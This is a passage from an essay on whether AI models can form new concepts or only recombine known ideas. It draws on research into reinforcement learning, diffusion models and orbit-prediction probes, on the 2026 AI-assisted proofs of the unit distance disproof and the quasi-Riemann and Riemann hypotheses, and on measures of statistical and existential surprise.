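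They also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of training computation, on text from the web. Talkie did worse on standard tests, though leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar in basic language and arithmetic. A twin like this would be a useful control for the relativity test. If a modern model of the same size can't work with general relativity even after reading about it, a vintage model's failure to invent it isn't evidence about whether models can invent. No vintage model is yet capable enough for its failures to be much evidence about Astra. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

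*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines how much a model could discover given its training data. It relies on the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to work out how much they haven't seen. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 30 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 30/1,000, or 3%. The paper applies the same reasoning to facts that appear only once in training text, which Kalai and Vempala used in 2024 to estimate how often a model must hallucinate. It argues that discoveries come from the same unseen portion, because by definition they are not in the training data. It places discoveries on a narrow frontier of plausible conjectures, beyond which nearly everything is false, and proves that even this frontier does not fully separate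 them from hallucinations.

If that is right, a model must be able to state unsupported falsehoods to make this kind of discovery, and much depends on whether someone can check its guesses. But the calculation counts the mass of one more moon and the idea of gravity as one fact each, so it can't show whether a model can form concepts.

### Training on one strategy and testing another

Researchers can control the last stage of a model's training instead of everything it has read. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *OMEGA*, using three tests adapted from Boden's three kinds of creativity. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems at about the level of a contest for strong high-school students and calculate the answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on some kinds of problem and tested them on others.

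In the exploratory test, the new problems need the same method but are harder. A model might practice counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, and then have to count them in a twelve-sided figure.

The compositional test requires the model to combine two skills it has practiced separately. In one example, the model practices finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. It must then find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second into (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

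The transformative test uses problems for which the method practiced in training is impractical. A training problem might be to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The model can go through the six possible selections of letters, count the arrangements of each and add them up, which gives 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases no longer works, because their number grows with n. But with unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat one letter n times need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

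Reinforcement learning markedly improved exploratory generalization, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. It helped much less with composition and hardly at all with transformative problems. When Sun and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2025 without further training, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero as the problems became more complex.

This is what one would expect from systems that can extend what they know but can't change their approach. However, subtracting the unwanted cases from a larger total is a standard trick in combinatorics that was almost certainly in the Qwen models' pretraining data, so the models only had to recognize that it applied here. Training that rewarded a different method on hundreds of similar problems may have made them less likely to do so. OMEGA therefore measures how flexibly a model switches between strategies, which matters, but not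 whether it can form a new one.

The near-zero scores also don't all reflect a lack of ability. Sun and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer early and then abandoned it while checking, and that some errors occurred because models avoided tedious calculations. An agent that can run code, as Astra can, would not have to do those calculations by hand. The results describe models from 2025, and the results on composition depend heavily on what the training rewarded.

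### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers now spend much of their effort on reinforcement learning, so it matters whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

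1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose, for example, that before training a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

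Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The original models could already produce most of the trained models' reasoning, but did so less often. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve. People who think LLMs recombine what they have learned often cite this study because it suggests that reinforcement learning narrows the range of reasoning a model tries without adding anything new.

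One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 23% chance of hitting it within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues reduced this worry by reading some of the solutions and by including programming problems, where guessing is much harder. A better objection is that a low enough chance of success is, in practice, the same as inability. When a solution takes twenty steps, raising the model's chance of getting each one right can make a hopeless search practical. Even if this only sharpens an old ability, the trained model can do something that nobody could in practice have got the original to do.

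Longer training also changed the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. Most were logic puzzles of kinds the original model handled badly, and the gains were smallest on tasks it already did well.

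In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had better control over what their model knew. They made up functions that rearrange or change strings of letters, and gave them meaningless names so that the model could not have read about them. The model first learned what each function does. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. Afterwards, the model could handle longer chains of functions than it had practiced. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not produce this ability, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems. The skill carried over to a different kind of puzzle if the model already knew the basic operations.

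These results probably explain why models were bad at combining skills in OMEGA. There, Sun and colleagues rewarded models for using each skill separately, and the models did not learn to combine them. Yuan and colleagues rewarded combining skills, and their model learned to do it in general. Developers of frontier models reward them for finishing long tasks that require many skills at once, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues did. The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing is therefore too strong, though what it added in this experiment was a better ability to combine skills. All of these findings are compatible with the view that models can combine skills but not form concepts.

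### Mosaics of training pictures

For one kind of AI, the diffusion models behind many image generators, researchers can show in detail that new output is a recombination of training examples. These models start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture appears. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a network that learned its training task perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures. At each step, it would move the noise towards an average of those pictures, weighted by how well each one fits the current noisy image. As the noise decreased, one picture would outweigh the rest. Real networks produce new pictures, so they must learn the task imperfectly, in a way that lets them do so.

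Kamb and Ganguli traced this to two limits in the design of convolutional networks. The network computes each pixel from only a small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. It therefore matches each patch to patches from the training pictures without using the rest of the picture. The result is a mosaic in which neighboring patches may come from different training pictures. If a picture has 100 patches and each could come from any of 1,000 training pictures, up to 10³⁰⁰ mosaics are possible, although most would not fit together. This also explains why image generators used to draw people with too many fingers, since each finger looks right next to its neighbor.

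Kamb and Ganguli used these two limits to derive a formula that predicts which picture a network will make from a given sample of noise. On several standard collections of small images, its predictions typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the pixels of the networks' output. Few other studies come this close to showing how an AI system makes something new.

The formula was less accurate for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. LLMs rely on attention throughout, so this work doesn't establish that they also build mosaics. It does show that output can be new, varied and pleasing even when every part is copied, so the novelty of a model's output is poor evidence of how the model made it.

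### Planets without gravity

Kepler found geometric rules that predict where a planet will be, and Newton later found the law of gravity that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also finds Newton's law. They simulated orbits in many solar systems and trained a transformer on sequences of planet positions to predict the next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't trained on.

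Next they trained the network a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on the planet at each point. Newton's law says that this force is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on a few examples, the network predicted the other forces badly. Those examples should have been enough if it had already organized its knowledge around masses and distances. The researchers then used a program to find formulas that fit the network's predictions. The formulas made no physical sense, and they differed from one set of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb.

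Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe, because it examines how a network tends to generalize from very little data. The board game Othello provides a simpler case. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that has learned the game should treat those sequences alike. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labeled sequences and look at how it labels the rest. They do this many times and calculate two scores:

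- R-IB = the probability that two sequences get the same label if they lead to the same position
- D-IB = 1 − the probability that two sequences get the same label if they lead to different positions

Both scores are necessary because a network that answered 0 every time would have a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. The Othello networks tended to group positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards were different. That makes sense, since their training only required them to predict a legal move.

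This is among the best evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require an understanding of the underlying law, because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data and the two views predicted different results. But the network was about the size of GPT-2 and was trained only on coordinates. Kepler's rules were enough for that task, so the training didn't require it to learn anything deeper, whereas Newton was also trying to explain why things fall to the ground and what causes the tides. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, now suggests judging AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict.

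*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined why the network had failed and found that its design made a large difference. A transformer with access to a long stretch of an orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. When the researchers restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit an ellipse, and its internal activity came to represent forces. As with the image generators, limiting what the network could look at changed what it learned. This undermines the claim that transformers can't find such laws. But the researchers chose the limit already knowing that in Newton's physics the next moment depends only on the present one, so they gave the network one of the law's main assumptions.

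LLMs have done better at finding a hidden structure when they already had a concept for it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. No single example identified the city, but when the researchers later asked about it without giving any hints, the models could often say that it was Paris. They had combined evidence from many examples without writing out any reasoning. However, Paris and its location were already in their original training data, whereas the orbit network had no concept of force and would have had to form one.

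Researchers can't repeat the orbit experiment unchanged on Astra, because its training text must contain Newton's law many thousands of times. They could instead simulate orbits under an invented law, show Astra only those orbits, and test whether it finds one simple formula that also predicts the forces. Success would show that Astra can find an unfamiliar law from data, though it would already know what a force is and that physicists look for such laws.

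## The mathematical proofs of 2026 as a test case

No model can have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Open problems in mathematics therefore avoid much of the contamination that spoils tests of commercial models, and a computer can check the answers. People who think that models only recombine existing ideas have to explain how recombination solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But showing that models do more would require finding something in the solutions that wasn't a combination of existing ideas.

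### From contest questions to the Riemann hypothesis

The year began modestly. One of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Much harder problems followed:

| Date (2026) | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
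| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | Proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time when an outside force pushes it | A large group of OpenAI agents |
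| 6 October | 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | An internal OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude |
| 20 November | Proof of the Navier–Stokes result without the outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI |

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a single formula. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere never sends two different points to the same place. Alpöge and Claude found a map of degree 7 that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place. The two-dimensional case, which interests experts most, is still open.

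The Riemann proof is at the other extreme. Alpöge released it as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in all. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file passed Lean's own checker and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

These proofs are the successes from a much larger number of attempts. OpenAI's October manuscripts contain 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, and the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The mathematician Terence Tao notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computation (Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*). Any human mathematician would solve far fewer of the 4,000, so the unsolved problems are not an argument against the models' intelligence.

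It is harder to rule out that a model had seen parts of a solution. When OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, researchers in the relevant fields suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. OpenAI trains on some users' conversations, so this is possible in principle.

### A short step that experts had avoided

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős put the points on a square grid. On a grid with spacing 1, the point (0, 0) is √65 away from (1, 8), (4, 7), (7, 4), (8, 1) and their mirror images, sixteen points in all, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all these distances into 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so on big grids the number of unit distances grows slightly faster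 than n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points could have more than n^(1 + o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) shrinks towards 0 as n grows. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, for a fixed ε above 0. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Such numbers have two whole-number coordinates, and numbers in other systems have more. Erdős in effect used more and more primes within one system. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through systems with more and more coordinates, then projected the points onto the plane. Earlier mathematicians had already built suitable number systems and used a similar trick to find numbers of the right kind. Alon and colleagues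 identify the growing number of coordinates as a novel ingredient, though it too has precedents in other problems.

Two of the nine authors explain why people had missed the counterexample. Will Sawin shows that the natural calculation in any one number system gives about the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggested that a more complicated system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of adding coordinates, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

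Timothy Gowers, another of the authors, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient list of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because she could also find the hints by trying all 2^k lists. Ten bits make about a thousand lists, and forty bits about a trillion. Gowers thinks the list for this proof was fairly short. It might start with "look for a counterexample", which seems to be a single bit but is worth more to someone who believes the conjecture. If she gives a counterexample a 5% chance, the hint is worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. He guessed that the human solution of a related Erdős problem had needed a much longer list, and he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof. But he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems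 that people couldn't explain away as easier than expected.

Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, put more weight on its originality. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Its work convinced him that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". He and Gowers could both be right, since a model can come up with an idea itself that is only a small advance on what experts know.

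Other models took the same step. Anthropic reported days later that Claude Mythos had found a slightly weaker disproof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that found the same central construction without internet access, though the people running it already knew a counterexample existed.

### Old ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

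ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself doesn't converge. Apart from the negative even numbers, the hypothesis says, every s at which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½. These zeros control how regularly the primes are spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most about x^θ, leaving out smaller factors.

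Before October 2026, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, this bound limits the error to about 10²¹, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result.

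Number theorists have analyzed this proof, so it is the best evidence of what a model contributed. They had long expected that such a result would need new concepts, but they found none. The proof relies partly on techniques pioneered by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and it connects old ideas in ways nobody had noticed. Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". So in at least one case, a model solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics by combining known ideas, which doubters say models are good at.

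### A candidate for a new idea

Hundreds of mathematicians gathered in a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Experts have had only two weeks to study the proof, but its outline is clear enough to see what is old in it and what might be new.

The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there are few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 points. He checked that the zeros repeat by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivative, so mathematicians had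 no obvious way to extend the argument to them.

As a substitute, Claude suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, with each lift replacing one extra repeat. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For X = 1,000,000, the chain has about 1,000 lifts, a length Alpöge thought other mathematicians would find astonishing. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the other main tools, which are also established and include Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory. Together, the tools give an upper bound on a sum over primes, and a zero to the right of the line would violate that bound.

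Alpöge contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. He had the idea of combining two arguments from a simpler setting, one of them quite new, and he guided the work towards a setting where they might apply. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by McBurnett, 2026, in *After the heroes*). Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but his account credits both of them, and the division is plausible. His contribution makes the Riemann proof a less clean test than the unit distance disproof, which a model produced in one shot.

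Using a chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros may be more than an application of known tools, and it is the best candidate for a new concept in any of these proofs. It doesn't seem to be an accident of the first version. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) keeps repeated theta lifts in a much shorter derivation, though it leaves one estimate unproved. Within ten days the company Axiom had also extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. But a new concept should also help with other kinds of problem, and these results all concern the Riemann hypothesis and its close relatives.

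### Measuring how widely a proof ranges

Mathematicians often say that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones. Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each file of a Lean proof to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it.

His first measure is the effective number of fields. It is 1 if every step is in one field, N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields, and between 1 and N if they are spread unevenly. One common formula with these properties is 1 / Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of steps in field i. A proof with half its steps in one field and a quarter in each of two others would get 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7. His second measure counts a link whenever one step uses another, and takes the share of links that connect steps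 in different fields.

Zador compared the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with three human ones: Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and a 2023 result by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields (29%). If its steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and linked at random, about 92% of the links would be between fields. So most of the proof is ordinary work within a field, with frequent borrowing from others.

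Zador warns that he is not a mathematician, that software produced the whole map, and that he had to classify the Fermat and Navier–Stokes files more roughly than the rest. Five proofs is also a very small sample, and the Riemann proof is enormous. A longer proof is more likely to touch many fields, and a Lean proof must include any background that the standard library lacks. It would be worth repeating the count on the shorter version of the Riemann proof that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made with Claude, which has about 300,000 lines.

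Even with a perfect map of mathematics, we could not tell whether a proof contains a new concept. Wiles also joined distant parts of mathematics, so machines aren't alone in crossing between fields, and a mathematician can form a deep concept within a single field.

### Tao's forecasts and the comparison with chess

According to Zador, Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October he said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make headway on the problem and that solving it would take something beyond current AI. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks after the podcast.

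The October forecast was badly wrong, but the March one may have been right. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, which leaves the other possibility Tao raised, a new connection. The problem may have gone unsolved for over 160 years because no single person knew all the necessary fields well enough to try the right combination. Many experts had assumed that mathematics lacked some concept essential to solving it.

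Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. On this view, finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. Buckmaster had already called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in September (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*).

The comparison makes the search sound too mechanical. No computer could search every branch of the tree, so a model succeeds only because it is good at choosing which steps to try. Liu adds that chess has a fixed set of moves, while a mathematician can introduce new objects, may be working on a problem with no solution, and often can't tell whether a partial result is progress.

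Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. That comparison is closer, because AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering. Liu thinks it is debatable where clever search ends and genuine intelligence begins. The proofs show that learned search can go much further than most people expected, but they don't settle that question.

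### Algebraic work and lasting concepts

Benson-Tilsen had discussed a smaller case of this in 2025, when a LessWrong reader asked why his dialogue with Demski didn't mention AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve uses an LLM to propose changes to a program, scores the results with another program, and keeps the best versions. It had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and better ways to pack hexagons into a larger hexagon.

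Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of AlphaEvolve's improvements had come from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", meaning work with material the system already had. The reader didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen replied that such gains were little evidence about AGI. He would see weak evidence if a system could "unlock" a new area for this kind of work, and fairly strong evidence if it came up with mathematical concepts on its own. Demski also found AlphaEvolve unsurprising. He thought LLMs could improve a search by focusing on promising candidates, but that it was unclear how far this would go.

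AI work in mathematics has now gone as far as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which fits Benson-Tilsen's description of algebraic work quite well. The chain of theta lifts is closer to unlocking an area of mathematics, because it extended Stepanov's method to the whole numbers. By Benson-Tilsen's standard, that is weak evidence of general intelligence.

It would be stronger evidence if mathematicians built on concepts from the models' work. So far they have mostly used its results and techniques. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the formulas of OpenAI's proof and lowers its bound of 7/8. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) makes another of the October results explicit and uses it in a large computation. AI did much of the work in both papers. In *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a person supplied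 the idea and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, a division of work that doubters would expect.

The history of algebra shows that a new concept can have more lasting influence than a theorem. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois soon explained which equations have such formulas by studying the symmetries of their solutions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's concepts transformed the subject. But nobody doubts that Abel had general intelligence, so a model's failure to produce a lasting concept doesn't show that the model lacks general intelligence.

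Developers have also mostly asked models for proofs, so we shouldn't read much into the absence of useful definitions. One could look for new concepts in the existing proofs by adapting the measure in *Proof Perplexity* (2026), which tests whether a limited search could recover each step from the library and the earlier steps. A good new concept should be hard to recover this way but make many later steps easy to recover.

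### Proofs that nobody understands

Some critics deny that the Riemann proof is an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Such a proof gives a mathematician her own reasons for believing a theorem, because she can in principle go through it without trusting anyone. A computer can check a formal proof that no person understands. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines is relying on a report, much as she would be if a trustworthy colleague told her it was true.

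Several mathematicians share the underlying concern. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal of human understanding. He wants universities to give credit for good explanations as they do for new proofs.

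De Toffoli and Duede may be right about what mathematicians should want, but this has little bearing on the intelligence of whoever or whatever found the proof. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas but few proofs, and others needed decades to prove some of the formulas, yet nobody concluded that he was unintelligent. A program that prints Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes gives its readers full understanding but has no intelligence.

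We do need to understand a proof to judge what it shows about its author. Until people have read it, they can't say whether it contains a new concept, and a list of the fields it touches is a poor substitute for reading it. The word "empty" may also apply only to the first few weeks. Besides the shortened Lean version and Holtz's derivation, there is now a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. It reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical terms, which still need proofs.

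### What the proofs rule out

If the quasi-Riemann proof is recombination, then recombination is not limited to minor or neglected problems, and can solve ones that the best number theorists had worked on all their lives. A year ago, many people would have accepted proving a famous conjecture as a test of whether a system can form new concepts. That test no longer works, because experts turn out to be poor judges of which conjectures need new concepts.

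Benson-Tilsen's two explanations for a surprising success are both still possible. The models may have more general intelligence than doubters thought, or these problems may have required less of it. The experts' reading favors the second explanation for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but it is too early to say for the Riemann hypothesis.

We also cannot assume that the same ability extends to other work. Tao attributes AI's progress in mathematics to three features: anyone can verify a proof objectively, the work needs no physical experiments, and AI has a large body of high-quality text to learn from. Few other activities have all three, and he describes AI's performance as inadequate on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

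Mathematicians' future work can settle the narrower question about concepts. If in a few years they are using chains of theta lifts, or a definition drawn from these proofs, on problems unrelated to primes, it will be hard to deny that a model helped to form a concept.

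## Two kinds of surprise: rare outcomes and unforeseen kinds of outcome

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised almost everyone, but nobody had trouble saying what had happened. At the start of 2026, a forecaster could have listed "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis this year" as a possibility and given it a small probability. Other events are of a kind that nobody would think to list. A physicist in 1890 who listed everything that might fog a photographic plate wrapped in black paper would almost certainly have left out uranium salt, because nobody knew about radioactivity.

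A statistical surprise is an outcome that the observer's model included as possible but unlikely. An existential surprise is a kind of outcome that the model didn't include at all. "Model" here means whatever the observer uses to form expectations, such as a theory, a spreadsheet or a habit of thought, not an AI system. "Existential" refers to what exists, not to extinction, so a harmless event can be an existential surprise. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a statistical surprise, because people have estimated its probability for decades.

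Both kinds of surprise depend on the observer. A photographic plate fogged by uranium would have been an existential surprise in 1890, before radioactivity was discovered, but by 1910 it would have been a known nuisance. The two terms are not standard, but researchers in several fields draw similar distinctions.

### Similar distinctions under other names

Boden's contrast between an improbable idea and a seemingly impossible one is the closest to the distinction between rare outcomes and unforeseen kinds of outcome. An idea is impossible only relative to some set of principles, and in a 1990 passage quoted in *The paradox resolved?*, she requires anyone who calls an idea creative to identify the principles that rule it out.

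Alan Turing said that computers often surprised him, because he did his own calculations in a hurry. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, calls such surprises trivial, because they come from our limited ability to store and process information. She contrasts them with surprises that make us question our understanding of ourselves or the world. "Trivial" is an unfortunate word, because even a very hard proof only brings out what was implicit in the axioms.

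The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He described three ways of arriving at a probability. For a fair die, we can calculate it from the number of faces. For a house fire, an insurer has to count how often similar houses have burned. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory has to rely on his own judgment, because his situation is so unusual that he has no valid way to group it with others. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

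Knight's uncertainty is not quite the same as existential surprise, because the manufacturer may know all the possible outcomes, such as a profit or a loss, and lack only their probabilities. Townsend et al. (2024) interpret Knight's true uncertainty as uncertainty about what is possible, which would make the two ideas more similar.

Some psychologists and computer scientists think surprise is a sign that the observer's model has failed. In 2009 the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. A commission investigated, even though those numbers were as probable in the second draw as any others. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (2019) that people are surprised when they notice a pattern where their model predicts only noise, because a pattern suggests some other cause. They also discuss a brick coming through the window, which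 is surprising because the observer would never have considered it.

### Surprise in bits

The usual measure of surprise uses only the probability p that the model gave to the outcome:

surprise = −log₂ p

Each time an outcome's probability halves, its surprise increases by one bit. A probability of ½ gives 1 bit, 1 in 1,000 gives about 10, and 1 in a million gives about 20. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) points out that these figures describe only the "small fictional world" of the model, which the observer provisionally assumes to be true.

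Improbability alone is a poor measure of what people mean by surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* gives the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every landing place is very improbable, but none of them surprises anyone or adds to what they know. A second measure, Bayesian surprise, therefore looks at how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the observation and P′(h) its probability afterwards, the Bayesian surprise is

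Σ P′(h) · log₂ (P′(h) / P(h))

Suppose you are 99% sure that a coin is fair and think there is a 1% chance that it has two heads. You toss it ten times. A mixed sequence such as HHTHTTHTHH carries 10 bits of ordinary surprise but only about 0.01 bits of Bayesian surprise, because it barely changes your beliefs. Ten heads in a row carry 6.5 bits of ordinary surprise, less than the mixed sequence, because a two-headed coin would be certain to produce them. But they carry about 5.6 bits of Bayesian surprise, because they raise the probability that the coin has two heads from 1% to 91%.

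This calculation works only because the two-headed coin was already on the list of hypotheses. Baldi and Itti, who developed the Bayesian measure, conceded that nobody had a precise account of how a learner realizes its whole set of hypotheses is unsatisfactory when it has no alternative (quoted by Maguire and colleagues). *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) sorts existing measures into three groups by how they use the observer's current beliefs. Since all three groups start from those beliefs, none can directly measure an existential surprise.

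### When the probability is zero

As p approaches zero, −log₂ p grows without limit, so an outcome with a probability of zero has no finite surprise. Bayes' rule fails too. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, so no evidence can ever raise it.

Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, uses an example by Feduzi and Runde. A woman wants to estimate the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones. After drawing red and black balls for a while, she draws a yellow one. Every hypothesis on her list, from "all red" to "all black", gave yellow a probability of zero, so updating with Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. She has to write a new list of hypotheses and start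 again. A person can do this easily, but Bayes' rule provides no way to choose the new hypotheses.

The obvious remedy is to add "something not on the list" to the possibilities and give it some probability. If she had allowed a 1% chance that the next ball would be some other color, the yellow ball would have carried 6.6 bits of surprise and she could have continued. Kaplan and Garrick proposed such a catch-all category for risk analysis in 1981, in reply to an imaginary critic who worried only about scenarios the analyst had not thought of.

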